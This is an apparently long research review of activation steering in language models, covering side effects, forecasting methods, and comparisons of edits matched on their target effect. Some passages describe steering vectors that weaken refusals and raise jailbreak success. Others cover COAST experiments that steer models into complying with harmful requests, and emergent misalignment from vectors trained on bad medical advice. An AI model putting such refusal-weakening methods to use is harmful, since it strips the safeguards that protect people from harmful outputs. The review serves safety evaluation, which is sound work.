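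Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Steering vectors tended to increase unsafe answers if they pointed against this direction and reduce them if they pointed along it. With the jailbreak that specified the opening sentence, cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variance in how steeply unsafe answers rose or fell with steering strength in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. The statistics for Qwen 3B imply that its regression used only about nine vectors.

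They then removed each vector's component along the refusal direction. If that component had caused the whole effect, the change in unsafe answers should have disappeared, but in the five larger models it shrank by an average of only 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed component. In either case, the cosine was much more useful for indicating the danger than for measuring its cause.

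Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. In their three models, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to a refusal direction and its effect on refusals was −0.09, −0.10 and −0.02. A useful check would need a clearly positive correlation. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. But Li and colleagues counted unsafe answers to harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues measured how strictly the model refused on ordinary and borderline prompts. A vector could make a model easier to jailbreak without changing how it handles borderline prompts. Ong and colleagues also compared about 50 vectors per model, a broader sample of what people might steer.

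A vector that points strongly against the refusal direction is therefore a good candidate for jailbreak testing, but a cosine near zero doesn't show that a vector is safe. Ong and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Korznikov and colleagues as another example of the cosine check, but that paper doesn't test for overlap with a refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that screening is practical. They found that a vector for a concept as harmless as "brand identity" could make Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, and that a vector that worked on one request often failed on others.

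One of their experiments shows how a cosine check could miss a dangerous component. They chose 20 random vectors that each made the model answer one harmful request, averaged them, and rescaled the average to the original length. The resulting vector made the model comply with other harmful requests about four times as often as ordinary random vectors did. Suppose each of the 20 had a cosine of 0.03 with some direction that weakens refusals, which a check on any single vector would barely detect. If the vectors are otherwise nearly orthogonal, their rescaled average would have a cosine of 0.03 × √20, or about 0.13, with that direction.

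### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own method accounts for what happens to the vector after it enters the model. It uses 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model and has two parts.

One is a probe for each behaviour. This is a list of weights, learned by linear regression, that predicts the judge's score for an answer from the activations four or five layers above the steered one. The other is a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steered layer. It estimates what the steering vector will have become by the time it reaches the probes. The forecast for a steering vector v and a behaviour with probe r is

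predicted side effect = r · (Wv)

For example, if Wv is (3, 1), a probe of (0.2, −0.4) gives a dot product of 0.2, which predicts that the behaviour will increase. A probe of (0.1, −0.5) gives −0.2, which predicts a decrease. Because the method represents the steered behaviour by a vector and the measured one by a probe, it can predict that steering behaviour A increases B while steering B decreases A. It can also predict changes in measured behaviours that have no working steering vector.

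Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on vectors whose measured side effects they had set aside, using the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes recognised reliably. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
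| Cosine similarity after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with W (the forecast) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe with the measured change in activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the side effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast beats cosine similarity but is still far below the limit. Most of the error seems to come from the probes, because replacing Wv with the change that steering actually caused made little difference. When Ong and colleagues refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. Both refitting the probes and copying from a similar vector require many of the steering experiments that the forecast was meant to avoid.

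The forecast has a clearer advantage over plain cosine similarity in ordering the side effects than in predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall. Among the tenth of effects that it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign of the change right in 68% of cases for Gemma-3-4B, 78% for Gemma-3-12B and 71% for Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases on the effects it predicted to be largest, and the differences between the two methods are within the range of chance.

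A user also couldn't rely on the flagged tenth to find the worst side effects. It contained only 18% to 23% of the largest effects, although the forecast predicted the right sign for at least 90% of those. Some behaviours are easy to disturb whatever the vector, so the average effect that other vectors had on each behaviour is a better guide to which will change most. Of the five behaviours ranked highest by this average, 42% to 54% were among the largest side effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the five ranked highest by the forecast.

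### Ranking vectors for the same behaviour

All of these results compare vectors for different behaviours, with one vector for each. A company choosing between two formality vectors needs to predict how their side effects will differ, and a method that predicts differences between behaviours may not be able to do this. For example, knowing that initiative is easy to disturb helps to predict large side effects in general, but it gives the same prediction for both formality vectors, so it can't be used to rank them.

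In principle, the forecast can differ between the two vectors. If v₁ and v₂ are the vectors, each multiplied by its chosen strength, the predicted difference in a side effect is r · W(v₁ − v₂). But W is estimated from ordinary activations, and the regression method that Ong and colleagues used shrinks W's response to directions in which those activations vary little. If two vectors differ mainly in such directions, as the long coding vectors may, their predicted side effects will be similar even if the real ones are very different.

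Another possible predictor is the length of Wv, which Ong and colleagues used to rank vectors by their total side effects. Its rank correlation with the measured totals was 0.51 in Gemma-3-4B, 0.79 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.65 in Qwen. After they adjusted for differences in steering strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the one for Gemma-3-4B was no longer statistically significant. A lower total is also not necessarily better, because a vector with many harmless side effects may be preferable to one whose only side effect is to weaken refusals.

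There is some evidence that vectors for the same behaviour can differ substantially in their side effects. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), an ordinary sycophancy vector raised the success rate of jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by about 10 percentage points. Removing a component averaged from vectors for three other behaviours cut the increase to 4.7 points and preserved the effect on sycophancy. Removing a component learned for that vector brought the rate below that of the unsteered model.

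To test whether a forecast can rank such alternatives, researchers would need to make several vectors for one behaviour with different recipes and adjust their strengths until the target effects matched. They would record the predicted ranking before scoring the other 66 behaviours on all six kinds of prompt and on jailbreaks. They should repeat this for many target behaviours, since a forecasting method could rank five formality vectors correctly by luck.

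Ong and colleagues' design requires 1,920 answers per vector, or 9,600 for five vectors, not counting the jailbreaks. The study could detect a single side effect as small as about 0.10 to 0.12 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two side effects has about √2 times as much noise, which raises the threshold to about 0.14 to 0.16 points. Halving that threshold would take about four times as many prompts.

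## Comparing edits that achieve the same target effect

To compare the side effects of two edits fairly, we first have to make the edits equally effective. Any vector looks safe at a low enough strength, because it hardly changes the model. Researchers usually adjust the strengths until both edits change the target behaviour by the same amount, and then measure the side effects.

### Matching the strengths

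Comparing edits at the same strength can give the wrong ranking. Suppose that two formality edits have these effects, where the accuracy loss is in percentage points:

| Strength | Formality, edit A | Accuracy loss, edit A | Formality, edit B | Accuracy loss, edit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | 1 | +0.3 | 2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | 4 | +0.6 | 8 |
| 3 | +0.3 | 9 | +0.9 | 18 |

In every row, A reduces accuracy half as much as B. But raising formality by 0.3 takes a strength of 3 with A and only 1 with B. At those strengths, A reduces accuracy by nine points and B by two.

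A researcher can find the matching strength by bisection. If a strength of 1 changes the target too little and a strength of 2 changes it too much, the researcher tries 1.5 next and keeps halving the interval until the effect is close enough to the goal. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) does this separately for each prompt. For its instruction-tuned models, it instead averages the effects over 12 prompts at each strength and compares the methods at strengths where their average effects are equal.

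The edit with smaller side effects at one level of the target effect may have larger ones at another. Suppose edit C lowers accuracy by one point when it increases formality by 0.2, and by twelve points when it increases formality by 0.4, while edit D lowers accuracy by three and five points. C is better for the smaller increase in formality and D for the larger one. We therefore need the curve of side effects against target effect, at least over the range we might use.

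The matching strength can also depend on where the model is used. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested vectors that raise or lower refusals in ordinary chat and in an agent set-up where the model uses tools over several steps. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector that induces refusals reached half its full effect at a strength of 33.0 in chat but 20.6 in the agent set-up. In all five cases that could be scored, the effect was larger in the agent set-up at some strengths and larger in chat at others, so a test at one strength could have favoured either setting. Two edits that match in chat may therefore need matching again before anyone compares them in an agent set-up.

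Matching edits on their target effect also prevents a weak edit from looking precise just because it is weak. *The Halt Vector* (2026) trains small add-on modules to reproduce the effect of a steering vector, and in one experiment adds a penalty for movement in other directions. The penalty cut this unwanted movement by about a factor of ten, but it also reduced the intended movement. The penalised modules still produced more unwanted movement relative to intended movement than modules trained by a different method.

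### Comparisons at the level of the next token

Matching is easiest when the target is a property of the next word. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered models towards particular verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run". They used bisection to make each method give the desired form the same probability. They then used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much each edit changed the relative probabilities of all other tokens.

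Their own method computes a new edit for each text, designed to disturb the other tokens as little as possible. At the same probability of the desired verb form, the difference-in-means edit had a median of 2.2 times as much KL divergence as this edit in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B, and a vector from a single pair of prompts had 3.5 times as much. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 1.8 and 2.9.

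The advantage did not hold in every case. In Llama, the difference-in-means edit caused less disturbance in 31% of cases, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.88 to 5.66. The number of cases also varied, from 142 for difference-in-means to 84 for the single-pair vector, presumably because some edits never reached the required probability. We therefore can't divide 3.5 by 2.2 to find how much worse the single-pair vector was than difference-in-means.

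*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) reports a similar result for two other steering methods. Both could bring the probability of the target concept close to 1, but in doing so one increasingly distorted the probabilities of unrelated tokens, while the other largely preserved them. The paper also tracks how the unrelated tokens are ranked, because their ranking can change considerably even when the KL divergence is low.

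These experiments show directly that edits with the same target effect can disturb the rest of the output by different amounts. However, they concern single tokens and simple grammatical changes, and a shift in token probabilities does not necessarily make an answer less accurate or less safe.

We can also fix the disturbance and compare the target effects. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) adjusted 960 control directions and one difference-in-means vector against sycophancy until each produced a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 on unrelated prompts. The difference-in-means vector then shifted Qwen3-14B's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23 logits. Only 5% of the 320 purely random directions shifted it by more than 2.35.

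We can also use this result to estimate how the KL divergences would compare if the target effects were equal. For small edits, the target effect grows in proportion to the strength, and the KL divergence in proportion to its square. A random direction with an effect of 2.35 would need 4.23 / 2.35 = 1.8 times the strength to match the difference-in-means vector, and would then have about 3.2 times the KL divergence. These edits may not be small enough for the estimate to be exact, but it shows why edits that have different target effects at the same KL divergence would have different KL divergences if we scaled them to the same target effect.

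Luo and colleagues made another 320 vectors by randomly swapping the two members of some prompt pairs before averaging. Four of these had a larger effect than the difference-in-means vector at the same KL divergence. All four pointed in a similar direction to it, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93.

### Twenty-three methods and eleven side effects

The broadest comparison is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026), an evaluation suite covering 23 methods, including steering vectors, more complex edits to activations, fine-tuning and prompting. Yang and colleagues used the methods to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B bring each of 500 concepts into their answers. The exception was full fine-tuning, which they tested on fewer concepts because of the compute it requires.

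A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept. The suite compares this target score with eleven measures of side effects:

| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | Relevance to the user's instruction; fluency |
| Knowledge and ability | MMLU (general knowledge); SuperGLUE (language understanding); MATH (mathematics); IFEval (following precise instructions) |
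| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
| Social bias | BBQ bias score when the context leaves the answer unclear; the same score when the context settles it |
| Refusals | Share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer; share of harmless requests that the model refuses |

Yang and colleagues score each of the eleven measures as the loss relative to the unsteered model, divided by the measure's full range. The composite side effect is the average of these losses, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range. For methods with an adjustable strength, they tested up to 14 strengths and plotted the composite against the concept score.

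Side effects generally grew with the target effect. The methods that trained edits by gradient descent tended to have better trade-offs than those that computed a direction from activations, such as difference-in-means. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because training, unlike averaging activations, takes account of the resulting text.

No activation method had both a higher concept score and a lower composite side effect than the main prompting method in either model. The prompting method asks another language model to write a short instruction for each concept and puts it before the user's question. The strongest activation method, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, more than prompting did, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Because the comparison includes prompting at only one strength, it doesn't show that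 prompting is better than steering at every level of the target effect, and someone who needs a stronger effect may still have reason to steer.

The wording of the prompt also affects how much relevance falls. In a separate test with 50 concepts on the larger model, a fixed instruction to use the concept even if it made no sense raised the concept score by 1.45 points but lowered relevance by 0.51. A-PSR raised the concept score by almost as much, 1.41, but lowered relevance by 0.20. The tailored prompt had a smaller gain of 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04.

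Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models. That is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% through the larger one, and some methods might do better at other layers. The concepts came from a list of sparse-autoencoder features and include many that nobody would want in every answer. The ranking might differ for formality or politeness, which can change an answer's style without changing its subject.

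### Near-ties within the suite

Some of the methods happened to reach nearly the same concept score, although Yang and colleagues didn't tune them to match. The table below shows three groups of such methods from their test with 50 concepts and English instructions. All three columns of figures are in points on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
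|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | PCA | 0.244 | 0.252 | 0.358 |
| Gemma-2-2B | LAT | 0.241 | 0.316 | 0.471 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SSV | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 |
| Gemma-2-9B | S-PSR | 1.223 | 0.326 | 0.142 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HyperSteer | 1.246 | 0.442 | 0.092 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ReFT-r1 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 |

The first four rows are the most relevant to steering vectors because each method adds a single direction at one layer. PCA uses the first principal component of activations on texts that contain the concept, while LAT uses the first principal component of activation differences between paired texts. SSV trains a vector to make example answers more likely, and ReFT-r1 trains one both to detect the concept and to produce it.

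SSV's gain was only 3% larger than ReFT-r1's, but it lost about 70% more of both relevance and fluency. The gap between PCA and LAT is smaller and could partly be due to chance, which can't be ruled out because the table has no confidence intervals. In the larger model, ReFT-r1 lost about twice as much relevance as HyperSteer and nearly three times as much as S-PSR. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a vector for each instruction, and S-PSR varies the steering strength from token to token.

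The methods tie on their averages over 50 concepts. Two methods with the same average may have succeeded with different concepts, so the table doesn't show that their vectors tied for any particular concept. It also covers only two side effects. A more careful test would match the vectors separately for each concept.

Two edits can also have nearly the same target effect on one set of prompts but not on another. On the smaller model, HyperSteer and S-PSR raised the concept score by 0.793 and 0.784 with English instructions, and HyperSteer reduced relevance less, by 0.34 compared with 0.59. With instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, HyperSteer reduced relevance more, by 0.72 compared with 0.52, but it also raised the concept score more, by 0.80 compared with 0.66. Its greater loss of relevance may therefore be partly due to its stronger target effect. To find out, we would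 have to match the two methods' target effects again in those languages.

### Narrow and general solutions

The methods in the suite had different side effects, although nobody designed them to. Researchers can also create such differences deliberately by training two vectors on the same examples and designing one to leave other behaviour unchanged.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) compares two steering vectors trained on bad medical advice. The first was trained only to reproduce this advice, but it also made the model give harmful answers on other subjects. This spread of bad behaviour to unrelated questions is called emergent misalignment. The second was trained with an added penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's answers outside medicine. It still made the model give bad medical advice but left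 its other answers largely intact.

Both vectors fit the medical examples, so a test with only medical questions could easily miss the difference. Questions about money or relationships would reveal it. The existence of a narrow vector shows that a model can give bad medical advice without the broad harm.

A small example shows why ordinary training might find the general vector anyway. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Bad medical advice has the gradient (2, 1), and bad advice on other subjects has the gradient (2, 0). We want to raise bad medical advice by 5. To first order, these two vectors both do so:

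| Steering vector | Bad medical advice | Bad advice elsewhere | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), general | +5 | +4 | 2.24 |
| (0, 5), narrow | +5 | 0 | 5 |

The general vector is the shortest one that reaches the target, because it points along the gradient of bad medical advice. If training starts from a vector of zeros, gradient descent moves straight towards the general vector. To get the narrow vector, training has to avoid the first number, which has the strongest effect on medical advice, and rely more on the second. The training objective doesn't favour this until we penalise changes on other subjects.

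If we limited the vector's length to 2.24, the best narrow vector would be (0, 2.24), which would raise bad medical advice by only 2.24. The general vector has the same length and raises it more than twice as much. Edward Turner and colleagues found a similar difference in real models, where the general solution fitted the training examples better than a narrow solution of the same size. Small random changes to the general solution also did less damage to its performance on those examples.

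Neither property makes the general vector the better edit to use. Training tends to produce it because the training score depends only on the training examples. We can also penalise changes in behaviour on other prompts, but the resulting vector then depends on which prompts we choose. A vector trained with a penalty on financial questions could still make the model give bad legal advice.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) computes such vectors from activations instead of training them. It fine-tunes a model on narrow data, runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and averages the difference between their activations. It then adds the vector to a model and tests for misalignment in other domains. If the fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour beyond that data's domain, adding the vector can produce that change too.

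### What a composite score hides

A composite of 0.10 over eleven measures could result from all eleven getting worse by ten points, or from two getting worse by 55 points while the other nine stayed the same. An edit with the second pattern might be unusable for one purpose and harmless for another.

Harms and benefits can also cancel out. Suppose a vector makes the model less likely to refuse requests of any kind, so the share of harmful requests that get unsafe answers rises by 30 points and the share of harmless requests refused falls by 30 points. In the suite by Yang and colleagues, these changes would add up to zero, and the composite would show no side effect.

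When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on each measure separately, the rankings often disagreed, especially in the smaller model. They were more consistent in the larger model, except that the ranking for refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

The conclusion about prompting doesn't depend much on giving the measures equal weight. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method beat the tailored prompt on both concept score and composite. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no method beat it in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few measures, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. A user who cares almost entirely about one or two side effects might therefore find a better method than prompting by looking at those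 measures directly.

Weighting side effects does not help with those that nobody measured. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested four models on seven behaviours, steering each behaviour up and down. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, it chose the strength with the largest target effect that kept the estimated loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a limit, allowing for sampling error. With a limit of three percentage points, 55 combinations had a usable strength, and 40 of those still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit on new questions.

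The same edits did more harm on tests outside the three protected benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, more than three times the limit set for the protected benchmarks. Each combination was tested on only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. Even so, two edits that score the same on the target and the protected benchmarks could differ considerably in mathematics.

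### Noisy judges

Many of these comparisons use a language model to score the answers. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier check of the judge model they used, in which five people each rated 30 steered texts. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 among the people. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one person, but people agreed with each other only moderately.

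Luo and colleagues had three people rate open-ended answers and compared the ratings with an automatic judge's. The judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.56. The judge failed their calibration test, so they treated its results as descriptive and based their conclusions on the human ratings.

Averaging over more answers reduces the effect of the judge's random errors but not its systematic ones, which can make two edits look matched when they aren't. If the judge scores longer sentences as more formal, an edit that lengthens sentences will reach the target score at too low a strength. We would then compare it with an edit that has a larger effect on formality, and underestimate the side effects of the sentence-lengthening edit.

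The form of the test can have a similar effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* set the edit strengths using multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to prefer one answer to another. When the same edits were applied to longer answers, sycophancy still rose and fell as intended. But the edits meant to increase refusals slightly lowered the average refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4. The edits meant to raise hallucination and those meant to lower it both raised it, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Human raters did not check these scores, but the results suggest that two edits matched on multiple-choice questions may not match when the model writes freely.

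### Ties that hide different prompts

Two edits with the same average effect can also affect different prompts. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), scores for the steered behaviour in Llama-8B clustered at 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, so steering tended to work either completely or not at all. If two edits each work on 60% of the prompts in such a model, both must work on at least 20% of all prompts, but each could work on another 40% where the other fails.

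Braun and colleagues found that steering can also move the model's answers the wrong way on some prompts. Luo and colleagues tested an anti-sycophancy vector that had an average effect of +4.23 logits over 128 questions, but on at least seven of them it moved the model towards the unwanted answer by 1.5 logits or more. Another vector with the same average might have no such failures, or might fail on different questions.

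*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* matches the edits separately on each prompt, which removes this problem. It shows which edit causes less disturbance for the same effect on the same prompt. But this may require a different strength for every prompt, while a company would normally choose one strength for all its users. A better comparison for the company would give each edit one fixed strength, chosen so that the average effects match, and then report the target effect and the side effects for each prompt.

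## Choosing the edit that disturbs least

If many vectors reach the same target score, we can choose a measure of disturbance and look for the vector that disturbs the model least. The simplest version of this problem has an exact answer, but that answer depends on the measure, and researchers have proposed measures that favour opposite edits.

### The cheapest vector for a given effect

As before, we want a steering vector v with g·v = c, where g is the gradient of the target score and c is the required change. For the price, we choose a square table of numbers Σ, the cost matrix, and set

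cost of v = vᵀΣv

If only the diagonal entries of Σ are nonzero, this is a weighted sum of squares. With 1 and 4 on the diagonal, written diag(1, 4), the sum is v₁² + 4v₂². Nonzero entries off the diagonal add terms that raise or lower the total when two numbers change together.

The cheapest vector with g·v = c is

v* = cΣ⁻¹g / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g)

A small change to v* keeps the target effect only if it is perpendicular to g. If v* minimises the disturbance vᵀΣv among vectors with that effect, no such change can reduce the disturbance. The gradient of the disturbance at v*, 2Σv*, must therefore be parallel to g, so v* is a multiple of Σ⁻¹g. The rest of the formula sets the length of v* so that g·v* = c.

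When g = (1, 1), c = 1 and Σ = diag(1, 4), the shortest vector with the required effect is (0.5, 0.5), and its disturbance is 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.25. In the formula, Σ⁻¹g is (1, 0.25) and the denominator is 1.25, so v* is (0.8, 0.2), and its disturbance is 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.8. Both vectors raise the target score by 1, but v* gets most of the effect from the first component, where a change of the same size disturbs less. It still changes the second component slightly, because disturbance grows with the square of the change and a small change adds little.

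The shortest vector is the least disturbing edit under a cost matrix that weights every direction equally, so preferring the shortest vector means choosing that matrix. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses the shortest vector. Its steering direction is perpendicular to a boundary between two classes of activation, and the paper proves that no other direction crosses the boundary with a smaller displacement.

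If we knew how other behaviours respond to a push, we could build Σ from their gradients. Each behaviour we want to preserve, with gradient k and importance w, would add w(k·v)² to the penalty on v. With fewer behaviours than activation dimensions, some directions would have no penalty, so Σ would have no inverse and many vectors could tie for the lowest penalty. Adding a small, equal penalty in every direction breaks the tie in favour of short vectors.

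If Σ is wrong, the formula can also choose an edit that does more harm than one that ignores Σ, because it puts most of the edit wherever Σ gives a low estimate of the disturbance. In the example, if changing the first number actually causes as much disturbance as changing the second, the formula's choice of (0.8, 0.2) has a true disturbance of 2.72, while the shortest vector's is only 2.

### COAST

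Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a method that they call COAST. They start from the assumption that directions in the residual stream correspond to features, such as a topic or a tone. If an edit changes the activation from h to x, the alignment with a feature direction f changes by f·(x − h). They define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all features other than the target, which gives

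collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from activations. They run the model on web text, collect 100,000 token activations at each place they edit, scale each to length 1 and average hhᵀ to get the second moment. If an activation is roughly a sum of features, then features that are often or strongly active contribute most to the second moment, so pushing along them counts as a larger disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues also considered using the feature lists from sparse autoencoders, but that requires a good autoencoder for every layer, and the version they considered ignores which features tend to occur together.

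COAST rotates the activation h instead of adding a fixed vector to it. The new activation x has the same length as h and a chosen cosine similarity with the target direction d. On a globe with d at the North Pole, the points with that cosine similarity form a circle of latitude. A plain rotation takes the shortest route from h to that circle, due north or south. COAST starts where the plain rotation ends, then moves along the circle in the direction that reduces collateral damage fastest.

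For example, suppose d is (0, 0, 1), h is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and we want a cosine of 0.6. Plain rotation gives (0.64, 0.48, 0.6). If we measure disturbance as the sum of squared changes to the three coordinates, weighted by diag(1, 9, 1), this edit has a disturbance of about 0.52. The unit vector with the same cosine that disturbs h least is about (0.56, 0.57, 0.6), with a disturbance of about 0.43. It keeps the second coordinate, which has the largest weight, closer to its original 0.6 and changes the first coordinate more.

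Nguyen and colleagues prove that if all directions perpendicular to d are equally disruptive, the plain rotation is the least disruptive edit. An appendix gives an exact solution for other cost matrices. If we drop the requirement that x and h have the same length, the solution becomes a move along Σ⁻¹d, which is the formula for v* with d in place of the gradient g.

In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues took only one step along the latitude. They also multiplied the chosen cosine by the absolute value of the activation's existing cosine with d, so that unrelated tokens would move less. Since a cosine is at most 1, this edit can weaken or reverse an activation's alignment with d but not strengthen it.

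### How much the cost matrix helped

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests. Their direction d was a difference-in-means vector from harmful and harmless prompts. They measured the attack's success rate and the models' accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At equal success rates, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with ordinary vector addition.

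Unlike vector addition, COAST rotates the activation and uses a cost matrix, so comparing it with plain rotation shows how much the matrix contributes. The table gives percentages averaged over steering strengths.

| Model | Attack success, rotation | Attack success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
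| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |

The largest gain in accuracy is 0.33 points, or about two questions in 600. COAST did better on both measures in two models, but chance could easily produce margins that small. Its gains were most consistent on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.3 points in all four models. Most of the advantage over vector addition therefore seems to come from the rotation. The cost matrix might have had a larger effect with more than one step. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a badly chosen step size explains the cases where plain rotation did better.

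They also report that collateral damage predicts lost accuracy. In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between the two was stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. However, they compared points from vector addition and COAST at many strengths. Stronger steering moves activations further and also lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the edit's size would correlate with the loss. To test the cost matrix, we would have to compare edits with the same target effect but different weighted costs, and check whether those with lower costs did less harm. We would also need to check that the weighted cost predicts accuracy better than the edit's plain squared length does.

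Another limitation is that COAST fixes a cosine rather than a measured behaviour. Suppose that d is (1, 0) and the behaviour has the gradient (1, 1). The edits (1, 0) and (1, −0.5) move the activation equally far along d, but the first changes the behaviour by 1 and the second by only 0.5. If the second disturbs the model less, a method that holds only the alignment fixed will select it, and part of the reduction in disturbance will come from steering less. COAST and plain rotation had somewhat different success rates even though Nguyen and colleagues used the same range of cosines for both.

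### Should common or rare directions be expensive?

COAST penalizes a direction more if natural activations use it a lot. Other researchers want the steered activation to stay close to those that the model produces on ordinary text, so they penalize rarely used directions more. A common measure of this closeness is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse of the covariance matrix to give a push a larger penalty in directions where activations vary less. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) uses this distance for detection, to measure how far an activation lies from those of text that follows a policy.

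Suppose that the two activation numbers in the first example average zero and vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4. COAST's cost matrix is then diag(1, 4), as before, and the inverse is diag(1, 0.25). The formula now gives (0.2, 0.8) instead of (0.8, 0.2):

| Steering vector | Target effect | Cost if common directions are expensive | Cost if rare directions are expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
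| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 2.60 | 0.20 |

The best vector by one measure is the worst by the other, and the shortest vector lies between them.

The reason to protect common directions is that many behaviours probably depend on them. A direction along which activations vary strongly across web text may carry the topic, the language or the position in a sentence, so pushing along it could change many unrelated answers. The GPT-2 experiments mentioned earlier support this, because random directions affected the model much more when they varied in the same way as real activations. On this view, a push along a rare direction would leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged.

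The reason to protect rare directions is that the later layers learned to process only the activations that the earlier layers actually produce. Training did not determine how they should respond to other activations, so a push that takes the activation somewhere new may have unpredictable effects. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds this view into a mathematical model of steering. The paper assumes, but does not derive, that capability declines as the activation moves away from the region where natural activations concentrate.

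Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, provide more direct evidence. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages formed a ring in the order of the days. They then steered the model from one day to another by replacing its activation with points along a path. One path was a straight line between the two days' averages, which cuts across the inside of the ring. The other followed a manifold, in this case a smooth curve fitted through the seven averages.

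On the curved path, the model's answer moved through the days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those of the unsteered model on questions about days, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. Averaged over the four tasks, the probabilities strayed 2.8 times as far on the straight path as on the curved one.

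They also tested whether steering can change one property without changing another. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk through the grid, and the model learned the layout from the walk. Steering along one dimension of a fitted surface changed the model's position in that dimension and hardly affected the other. Straight-line steering again made the position jump.

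*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast when steering a model towards a chosen probability distribution. Steering along the straight path produced predictions far from the intended family of distributions, while steering along the curved path kept them much closer. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the manifold from unlabelled data, so the researcher doesn't have to average the activations for each answer. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) is an earlier method with a similar aim.

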